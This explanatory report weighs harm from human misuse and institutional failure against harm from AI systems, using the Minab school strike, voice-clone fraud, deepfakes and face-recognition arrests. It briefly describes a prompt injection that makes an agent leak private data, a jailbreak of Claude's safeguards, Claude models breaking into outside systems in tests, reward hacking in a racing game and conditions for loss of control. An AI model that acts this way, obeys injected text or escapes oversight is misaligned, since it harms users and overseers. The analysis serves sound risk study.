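# People or AI: which poses the greater near-term risk, and how frightening media coverage affects AI policy

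## How the question arose and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm because people use it badly, or because the systems themselves behave in ways nobody wanted. Specialists disagree about which is the greater danger over the next few years. They also disagree about the effect of frightening news coverage of AI. Some think it pushes governments into bad policy, while others think governments would hardly act without it. The two disputes developed together, often in the same documents.

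### From 2014 to the autumn of 2026

An early form of the first dispute appeared in a British newspaper in 2014, when a science-fiction film about a superhuman machine was in the cinemas. The physicist Stephen Hawking, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, wrote together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek that AI's short-term impact "depends on who controls it" and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". The University of Cambridge (2014) announced the article on 6 May as a call for more research. Three of the four authors sat on the advisory board of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.)

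The paper ordered the dangers by when they might arise. In the near term, armies were considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation. Machines that repeatedly improve their own design and outwit the people who built them came only further ahead. Because the trouble with people came first and the trouble with machines came later, nobody had to choose between the two.

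In 2023 that order became less clear. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed it. In a single series of questions, the letter presents propaganda, the automation of jobs and the "loss of control of our civilization" as matters to decide now.

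Four researchers whose work the letter cited answered it on 31 March. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the harms from AI already exist and "follow from the acts of people and corporations" that deploy automated systems. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* used the word "fearmongering" in its headline. The dispute was now about how alarm affects public debate as well as what is dangerous.

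The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement on 30 May. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks and asked governments to confront the risk of extinction as well. The organisers thought the public was hearing too little about extinction, whereas Gebru and colleagues thought it was hearing too much. According to the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about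 the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion.

The 2014 timeline could still seem sound in 2025. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, quotes the contrast that Hawking and his co-authors drew, places general and superhuman intelligence far off, and recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent harms. Its argument rested partly on the state of the technology in July 2025, when it found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research at even the level of an ordinary human technician.

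By the autumn of 2026, that premise no longer held. AI systems were doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, and agents were working on real computers. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. People inside the companies were uneasy, and one researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The questions of who controls AI and whether anyone can now concerned the same few years.

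### What an AI agent is

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, whereas a chatbot returns an answer and a person decides what to do with it. Agents usually run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. A person sets a goal, such as finding and booking a meeting room. The model generates a step, such as opening a web page, and ordinary software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message that it has finished.

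Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define an agent by much the same features in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that grew out of an intergovernmental summit in 2023. An agent adapts as it goes, uses tools, acts on its surroundings and pursues goals with little or no human oversight. It may also hand parts of the job to other agents, and one agent's error can then spread to the next. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year later, agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

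Agents matter to the argument about risk mainly because they can act without a person checking first. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can still reject it, but an agent that misreads an instruction can send an email, delete a file or spend money before anybody looks. Bengio and colleagues say agents' failures can do more damage because people have fewer chances to intervene.

Agents also increase the risk from people. A criminal can give an agent work that once required an accomplice, and an employer who uses one has a new thing to supervise. An outsider can turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection.

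### Misuse, institutional failure, malfunction and misalignment

*Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and the system does what that person wants. A fraudster who clones a customer's voice to get through a bank's telephone checks is misusing AI. The system works well in such a case, so making it more reliable would help the fraudster rather than prevent the harm.

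*Institutional failure* means unintended harm that arises because a company, agency or government chose, deployed, checked or supervised an AI system badly. The same bank would be an example if it let a program refuse loans for a year before anyone examined the refusals. A simple division of AI risks into misuse and accidents has no good place for harm that nobody intended but somebody could have prevented. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant put negligence between the two. Another, Rohin Shah, said that the Boeing 737 MAX disasters count as accidents and that people still blame Boeing for them.

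In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had identified a different gap. AI might destabilize nuclear deterrence, for instance, even if nobody misused it and no system malfunctioned. Institutional failure is the closest category for such cases, though it fits only loosely when every government has acted sensibly from its own point of view.

*Malfunction* here means that an AI system fails at the task it was given, as when the bank's chatbot quotes an interest rate that the bank has never offered. Bengio and colleagues list documented cases, including a system that cited an airline's reduced fares for bereaved passengers when no such policy existed. They use the word more broadly, for any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, including loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The narrower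 sense is more useful for comparing dangers, because a system that does its task badly needs a different remedy from one that is competent at the wrong task.

The second of those is *misalignment*, in which an AI system competently pursues something its developers or users did not want, or pursues their goal by means they would forbid. For example, the bank tells an agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and the agent closes them all unread. Brookings describes an experiment in which developers rewarded a program for the points it scored in a racing game, expecting it to learn to win. It instead learned to drive in circles collecting points. "Pursues" here describes a system's behaviour and does not imply that it is conscious or has wishes.

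Misalignment also falls far short of loss of control. Somebody at the bank will notice the missing complaints and switch the agent off. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control requires three conditions together: the system is capable of undermining human control, it tends to use its capabilities that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. The last condition depends on a human decision, so even the clearest example of danger from AI itself also involves people.

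### How soon and how large

The *near term* is roughly the period to 2030. This boundary comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to compare AI risks with one another. The study asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the five years from late 2025 to late 2030. Forecasts of what AI might do by the end of the century do not directly give a five-year figure.

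The same survey provides the usual definition of *catastrophic harm*, which is more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of loss. These thresholds differ greatly in severity. Hurricane Katrina did over 100 billion dollars of damage in 2005, so it would meet the financial threshold, but its death toll was hundreds of times too small to meet the other. A catastrophe in this sense can therefore fall far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also counted harms without a price, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

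Their list of risks also shows how hard it is to separate the dangers posed by people from those posed by AI. One entry covers weapons and cyberattacks, where a person uses AI as a tool. Another covers dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both, as Saeri and colleagues say. A high score for dangerous capabilities therefore doesn't by itself support the view that AI is the main problem.

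### Two questions that need separate answers

Whether people or AI systems pose the greater risk can depend on what "greater" means. Bengio and colleagues define a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a risk can be greater because the harm is more likely or because it is more severe. Telephone fraud happens every day and usually takes modest sums, while an AI system that escapes control might never appear but might be ruinous if it did. Someone who adds up all the harm to expect by 2030 could rank these dangers differently from someone who asks only where a catastrophe is most likely to come from, even if both use the same facts and neither makes a mistake.

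The question about the media is different because it concerns cause and effect. The claim that frightening coverage damages AI policy is true only if the coverage is frightening; it changes what voters or officials believe or pay attention to; that change affects a law, a budget or a regulator's priorities; and the result is worse than calmer coverage would have produced. The claim that alarm helps requires the same steps, except that the result must be better. Testing either claim requires some evidence of what governments would have done otherwise, which even perfect knowledge of how dangerous AI is would not provide.

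The tone of a report also doesn't settle whether the danger is real. A newspaper can be alarmist about something that deserves concern, for example by illustrating a genuine break-in by an AI agent with a red-eyed robot from a film. The business pages can calmly describe a hospital's purchase of diagnostic software and leave out how often the software is wrong. *Fear framing* means presenting AI mainly as a threat, in words or emphasis likely to alarm, whether or not the alarm is justified.

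A story's accuracy also doesn't determine whether its effect on policy is good. An exaggerated story might help a safety agency get money it needed, and an accurate one might frighten legislators into passing a law that does nothing about the danger the story described. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the gravest threat of the decade can consistently want less alarming headlines, while someone more worried about fraudsters and careless companies can want more alarming coverage of them.

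## What it means to say that people, or an AI system, caused a harm

Comparing the harm that people do with the harm that AI does requires a rule for deciding which of them caused a given harm. In everyday speech, the cause can mean at least four things: whoever acted last, whoever intended harm, whoever's absence would have prevented the harm, or whoever could most easily prevent the next one. After an ordinary mugging, the mugger is a fair answer to all four, but the answers differ once an AI agent does some of the work.

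### One fraud and four answers

Suppose a man finds a recording of a student's voice on social media. He gives a commercial AI agent the recording and the phone number of the student's grandmother, tells it to get money out of her, and goes to bed. He does not speak her language, but the agent does. It calls her in her grandson's voice, says the police are holding him, and persuades her to read out a passcode from her bank. It then logs in to her account and sends $6,000 to an account opened that morning. The bank has no rule that would delay such a payment.

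The AI agent acted last, producing the words and moving the money while the man slept. A record of that night alone would show no other culprit. But the man intended the harm and the agent did what he wanted, which is why the case counts as misuse.

The list of causes is longer if it includes everyone whose absence would have prevented the fraud. Nobody would have tried to rob the grandmother without the man, and he could not have held a conversation with her without the agent. She would also have kept her money if the student had never posted the recording or if the bank had held back the payment. This test therefore counts some people who did nothing wrong as causes.

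The man could prevent the next fraud simply by staying honest, but a policy can't rely on that. Of those whose behavior a rule can change, the bank is probably the best placed to prevent it. Holding large first payments to a new account for a day is a small burden and would also stop frauds that involve no AI. The developer might help too, by making the agent refuse to imitate a voice without its owner's consent. Neither the bank nor the developer wanted the grandmother to lose her money, and the bank may have followed every regulation that applied to it.

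So a person who blames AI for this fraud and a person who blames people can agree on every fact, and each can attribute 100 percent of the loss to the cause they blame. None of the loss would have occurred if either the man or the agent had been missing, so their shares add up to 200 percent. Adding the bank brings the total to 300 percent.

The same thing happens when the tool only makes a crime easier. Another fraudster might deceive 10 households a month by telephone and 100 with an agent. Removing the fraudster prevents all 100 losses and removing the agent prevents 90, so their shares come to 190 percent. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, makes the shares add up to 100 percent by averaging what each party adds over every order in which they might have joined. The fraudster adds 10 losses if he comes first and 100 if the agent was already there, an average of 55. The agent adds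 nothing if it comes first and 90 if the fraudster was already there, an average of 45. These shares add up only because the rule makes them do so, and a ban on such agents would still prevent 90 losses, not 45.

A tool that is necessary for a harm may still have substitutes. If the fraudster could switch to a rival product in five minutes, withdrawing one company's agent would prevent almost no losses, but withdrawing every such agent would prevent 90 a month. Each company could therefore truthfully say that withdrawing its own product would make almost no difference.

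### How the MIT taxonomy records a cause

Researchers who sort hundreds of cases cannot go through all this every time, so they use simpler schemes. One is the causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks drawn from many sources. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms compiled mostly from news reports, applies the taxonomy to its entries, using labels assigned by software.

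The taxonomy has three variables. *Entity* records whether a description presents a human, an AI system or something else as the main cause. The label "AI" applies when a risk arises from the system's own decisions or actions, such as generating harmful content. "Human" covers choices like using poor training data, designing a system maliciously or using it improperly. *Intent* records whether the harm was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, though the definition doesn't specify whose goal. *Timing* records whether the risk occurs before or after a system is put into use. Each variable also has an "other" category for unclear cases.

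The telephone fraud was clearly intentional and clearly happened after deployment, but its entity is harder to decide. The man used an AI system improperly, which makes the entity human, but the system made the call and the transfer, which makes the entity AI. Both definitions fit, so the coder has to choose one. The totals for each label imply that at least 127 of the database's 988 classified incidents combine an AI entity with an intentional harm. Some of those are probably cases like this one, in which a person supplied the intention and an AI system produced the words or pictures.

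The phrase "presents as the main cause" means that the entity variable measures how somebody described an event. If one reporter writes that an AI scam robbed a pensioner and another writes that a conman robbed her with a cloned voice, the same crime could be coded under different entities. Counts made with the taxonomy, which bear on the question of which risk is greater, therefore partly reflect how the press describes events. The scheme also records only one main entity, so it leaves out the bank.

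### Accident, misuse and structure

The common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse similarly obscures earlier causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that both categories tend to focus on "the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Policy then focuses on that step too, so governments try to prevent misuse by changing a malicious person's motives or access, and hope for a more patient, competent or cautious engineer to prevent accidents.

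Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, *structure*, for situations in which the risk would stay much the same whichever single person behaved differently. Their comparison is with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. One of their examples is the outbreak of the First World War. On a prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to turn a crisis into a war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.)

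Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, so better vision software would not have saved the victim. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend changing such pressures as well, through regulation and legal liability.

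The AI researcher David Krueger went further in January 2023, in the post that opened the discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change, and he objects less to the words "accident" and "misuse" than to presenting them as the only options. "Accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable when the people responsible could see the danger and did not take it seriously enough. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain who wants to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. Krueger instead expects fairly selfish people to accept some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves.

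A commenter called zeshen replied that the labels still point to different remedies, and used guns as an example. If an actor kills someone with a real gun he thought was a prop, film sets need better safety protocols. School shootings call for legislation and security, and deaths in war call for better relations between countries. All three have complicated causes, but nobody would propose the same solution for them. Krueger conceded that the distinction might be useful "in some very limited contexts", but said that AI is very unlike guns.

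Others defended the distinction between accidents and misuse for a different reason. Steven Byrnes finds that people new to the subject, on hearing that AI might kill everyone, assume that somebody would have wanted it to. They keep assuming this even after he has repeatedly explained that he means the opposite, so he needs words that distinguish the two. Rob Bensinger would call it an accident if a would-be dictator built a powerful AI system and failed to make it obey, however wicked the plan, because the dictator's wishes would no longer affect the outcome. But Byrnes came to agree with Krueger that the two labels do not cover every case. If the AI systems of two countries each fight the war that their generals asked for, and humanity dies in the crossfire, he would call it neither an accident nor misuse.

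Krueger is right that the pair is a poor way to divide all the risks, and the Uber crash shows what it can hide. The reply about remedies holds in a weaker form, in which a single case can have several labels. Safety investigators already work this way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from aviation and treats an incident as the result of a sequence of three kinds of cause: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it was running, and the error it then made.

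Ezell and colleagues give the example of a prompt injection that makes an agent send a user's private information to a stranger. The developer filtered the agent's inputs badly, and a web page contained malicious text. Better filtering would help, and so would keeping agents away from sites known to be dangerous. Nobody has to decide which of these factors was *the* cause. If a factor could fall under two headings, they advise choosing the one that best helps to find a fix.

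### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), though other counts differ somewhat. The school, which had its own website by 2026, stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the compound until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images described by Air Force Times.

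The Washington Post had reported that the Pentagon was using the chatbot Claude to identify and rank targets in Iran, and people soon asked whether it had mistaken the school for part of the base. In his 8 March column for The Philadelphia Inquirer, *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain*, Will Bunch described the debate and called the issue "both important and something of a red herring".

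By 11 March the press had reported the preliminary findings of a Pentagon inquiry, which pointed to American responsibility and outdated data. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had also examined whether AI models were to blame. It added that Claude does not directly create targets but works with other software, including the Maven Smart System, to identify points of interest.

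Maven, built by the data company Palantir, now mattered more than Claude. It brings satellite images, radar and other intelligence into one program where staff can plan a strike. It can suggest targets and help rank them, while Claude scans and summarizes documents for it. On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target.

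Two articles that month blamed people for the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound had probably been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database, and had overlooked changes in satellite pictures. Reviewers would have checked the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but the old information gave them little reason to doubt it. Kevin Baker, in the Guardian on 26 March, likewise blamed an outdated entry in a military database and years of human choices.

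Albergotti's sources were largely describing how the military normally picks such targets, which is weaker evidence than a record of how it picked this one. Later reports supported their point about old data but described a larger role for AI. Bloomberg spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, and EconoTimes summarized what they said. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

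The United Nations mission's report, published on 17 September, dealt mainly with the law. It found an indiscriminate attack that resulted from "a reckless failure of target verification", as Rona (2026) puts it in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. The mission's experts also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that no missile had gone astray, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This means that somebody aimed at the building, but not necessarily that they knew it was a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

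The Pentagon has its own answers to many of these questions. Members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but by 23 October it had not published them or announced a date for doing so. Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

The accounts agree that the targeting information was out of date. They leave at least three things unsettled.

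No published evidence shows whether the strike would have happened without Maven. If the site had been on the list for years, officers might have chosen it anyway. But Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and a slower process might have delayed the strike or given someone time to look up the school.

Claude's part is also uncertain. According to earlier reports that The Decoder cited, Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is hard to reconcile with the smaller role that The New York Times and Albergotti described, though "suggesting targets" and "identifying points of interest" may describe much the same work. EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg mentions only Maven in connection with the school.

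The third uncertainty is whether anyone saw a warning. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays an account from CNN's sources, who said that officials had ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the alerts were built into the Pentagon's targeting platform. According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times reported instead that people had missed an analyst's note about changes at the site and that computer systems had failed to exchange information. Both reports could be true. An officer who dismisses an alert has made a choice, but if the note never appeared on the officer's screen, the fault lies with whoever was responsible for connecting the systems.

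The four questions have different answers here as well. A person probably acted last, though this rests on the retired general David Petraeus's own assessment. No public evidence shows that anyone meant to kill schoolchildren. An accurate record would very likely have prevented the strike, but the effect of removing Maven is unknown. On present evidence, the strike was mainly an institutional failure. Maven, which is software for finding military targets, may also have malfunctioned in the sense that it recommended a school, but it was working from a false record. None of these accounts describes misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's third category also fits, because a tool that produces targets faster puts pressure on everyone who has to check them.

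### "AI error" and "human error"

Bunch objected that the debate about Claude suited the people in charge. He wrote that the Pentagon and the White House would surely prefer the public to blame "a faceless computer program". A sentence such as "an AI error destroyed a school" omits the people who approved the target, left the record uncorrected or cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Software cannot resign or stand trial, so if the public blames it, nobody has to answer for the deaths. Krueger makes much the same complaint about the word "accident".

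A writer can have this effect without wanting to excuse anyone. Erfan (2026) fiercely criticizes the Trump administration in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. His opening paragraph lists outdated intelligence, a gutted civilian-protection office and reliance on an AI system. Of these, the headline mentions only the AI, and its "Pentagon" refers to unnamed people describing a review that the Pentagon had not released. Albergotti's headline has the opposite fault, because "Humans — not AI" rules out a contribution from AI that later reporting supports.

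The phrase "human error" can be just as misleading. If staff trusted Maven too readily, the simplest response is to tell them to be more careful, but that leaves the software unchanged, and people will predictably rely on a system that does hours of work in minutes, especially in the first hours of a war. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Designers of a targeting system can plan for that, for example by blocking approval of a site until a person has looked at a recent photograph. If alerts about old data did appear and staff could ignore them, the design deserves scrutiny as well as the staff.

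Aviation investigators have a way to avoid both mistakes, a four-level scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe. The levels are the unsafe act (such as a pilot's slip), the conditions that made it more likely, the supervision, and the organization's own practices. Investigators still treat a pilot's slip as a mistake, but they also examine the other levels. For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues want developers and the organizations that use the agents to keep activity logs and technical documentation that investigators can request. Comparable records from Maven could show what the staff saw about the school before they approved the strike, and whether that included a warning.

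Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The best way to prevent a harm is not always to correct whatever caused it. Albergotti argued that a closer look at the satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike, and that AI can take in far more of this information than human analysts can. But the new AI checks also give busy staff another machine's output to trust, and Bloomberg's sources described too much trust in a machine's output as one of the failures.

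## Harm from misuse and from institutional failure

Misuse increases when AI lets people who intend harm do more of it. Institutional failure needs a different explanation, because someone was usually responsible for preventing the harm.

### What AI changes for someone who means harm

AI reduces the skill needed to commit a crime. Someone who cannot write good German, retouch a photograph or program a computer can ask a model to do it. AI also lowers the cost of each attempt, which largely determines who is worth attacking. Suppose a fraudster pays callers $20 per attempt, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and a success brings in $5,000. Each attempt brings in $5 on average, so he loses $15 and looks for richer victims. If a program makes the call for 10 cents, he gains an average of $4.90 per attempt. He would still make money even if the program were only a tenth as persuasive as his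 callers.

AI lets a fraudster hold thousands of conversations at once, while a human caller can hold only one. It also makes imitation more convincing. A grandson's voice on the telephone or a chief executive's face on a video call used to be fairly good proof of who was speaking, but a fraudster can now copy either from a short recording.

Misuse causes harm only when someone with a motive obtains a suitable model and gets past the victim's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but an email asking a company to update a supplier's bank details reads the same whether the supplier or a thief requested it. Refusals therefore work best against plainly harmful requests. A finance clerk can catch the fraud by calling the supplier to confirm the change, whether a person or a model wrote the email.

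### Fraud and cloned voices

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related cybercrime separately. Of the roughly one million complaints the public filed in 2025, 22,364 contained AI-related information. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, a little over 4 percent of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints.

Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related total. Some of them use a fabricated video of a celebrity or chief executive recommending the investment. Scams that clone the voice of a relative in trouble, as in the example of the grandmother and her passcode, belong to a category that cost victims just over $5 million. Individual losses differ in much the same way. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a summary of new entries in the AI Incident Database, lists a resident of Indore, India, who reportedly lost about $2,000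 to an imitation of a relative's voice, and a pensioner in Ontario who reportedly lost nearly $1 million to a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister.

The FBI's count could be too low or too high. Victims can mention AI only if they noticed it, and the FBI believes that many do not. But some scams sell AI products that do not exist. Atherton records a network of AI-themed investment sites and a deepfake of Ireland's prime minister promoting something called Quantum AI. Someone who lost money to either would probably mention AI in a complaint, whether a person or an AI wrote the script.

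The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion after allowing for unreported crime, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times what the FBI recorded. The federation seems to have assumed that victims of AI fraud report it as often as victims of other online crime do, in which case the larger figure adds no information about AI's share.

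### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fabricated picture or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm it does. In the FBI data, 1,764 extortion complaints mentioned AI and reported losses of less than $3 million in total, though the category covers all extortion, not just cases involving sexual deepfakes.

Surveys give a better idea of the number of victims. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in February 2026 that people had made sexual deepfakes of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries within a year. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about three million sexualized images in just 11 days around the start of 2026. That figure can't be converted into a number of victims, because users could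 ask for many pictures of the same woman.

Many of the people who make such images have no special skill. The suspects in Atherton's list include school students in Tasmania and Texas. An earlier roundup by Atherton includes a former teacher in New Orleans who allegedly made fake nude pictures of girls from their social media photographs. On a larger scale, a New Jersey man allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. His case is one of those under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 American law against publishing intimate images, real or fabricated, without consent.

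Access to the tool matters more in image abuse than in fraud, because a bank can hold back a suspicious payment, but most of a girl's classmates will have seen a fake picture of her before a platform takes it down. Limits on what image generators will produce are among the few measures that prevent the harm.

### Extortion by computer, and biological weapons

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into and extort at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped choose which data to steal, analyzed the victims' finances to set the ransom, and drafted the threats. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Because victims may not have paid, the number of victims is firmer evidence than any estimate of the loss. Atherton lists a later case in which someone reportedly got around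 Claude's safeguards and used it to help steal sensitive data from the Mexican government.

Such cases hardly show up in crime statistics. In 2025 the FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Only 16 of them mentioned AI, and those 16 recorded no losses. Someone who watches a fake video of a celebrity may later realize it was fake, but a hospital with locked files usually can't tell whether a model wrote the code. AI developers can see more because the criminal's requests pass through their servers, but they see only how their own products are used, and they choose what to publish.

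The published assessments of AI's role in biological weapons concern a possible danger, not recorded victims. Bengio and colleagues reported in the International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Anthropic did this in May and OpenAI in July. Neither company said it had shown that its model gave novices this ability. The assessments support taking precautions but don't quantify the added risk.

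### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Police face-recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns the most similar faces. It can return an innocent lookalike, and often will if the culprit isn't in the database. Officers therefore have to check whether a match is the right person, and most of the known failures happened at that stage.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother of five, was babysitting in Tennessee in July 2025 when marshals arrested her for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), police in neighboring West Fargo had run the photograph from a fake identity card through their own software, which pointed to Lipps. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also submitted surveillance pictures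 of the woman who used the card. Fargo's police chief pointed out that the photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it.

Lipps spent more than five months in custody. According to her $10 million lawsuit, summarized in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she spent part of that time waiting in Tennessee while authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. Prosecutors dropped the fraud charges after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Detectives in West Fargo had the same match and a similar crime to solve, but they charged nobody because they did not think they had enough evidence.

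The warrant process is supposed to catch such mistakes by requiring an officer to show a judge good reason to suspect the person, but the judge sees only what the officer submits. Police accused Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU, which represents him, alleges in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that police left important facts out of their warrant request. An employee had called the suspect a regular customer, and a search of license plate records had not found Dillon's car near the restaurant.

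Many departments also have a rule for this technology that treats a match as only a lead and requires officers to find other evidence before they arrest anyone. *Arrested by AI*, the Washington Post's summary of its investigation for the Online Journalism Awards, reports that at least 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. According to Biometric Update, the reporters identified 75 departments that use the technology, 40 of which shared arrest records, and 23 of those had records detailed enough to check. So 15 of the 23 departments that could be checked had made at least one such arrest, but the share of arrests affected is unknown.

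The rule fails partly because officers count the wrong things as other evidence. They often compare the two faces themselves, or show a witness the matched photograph among several others. Neither check is independent of the software, which selected the person for that resemblance. The other people in the lineup look less like the offender, so an honest witness picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind.

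Warnings also get lost as a match passes from one person to the next. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals that someone made in Maryland while she was with her family in Oklahoma. Nobody checked whether she could have been in Maryland. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national mailing list, and a person on the list ran it through face-recognition software. The investigator told police in one county that the match came from software. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" Williams as a suspect in the first case, so they had no reason to think of the rule about software.

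Defendants could challenge a weak match if they knew about it, but the Post found the authorities routinely failed to tell them. Even an outright ban can fail. Police in Austin and San Francisco got around local restrictions on the technology by quietly asking neighboring forces to run searches for them.

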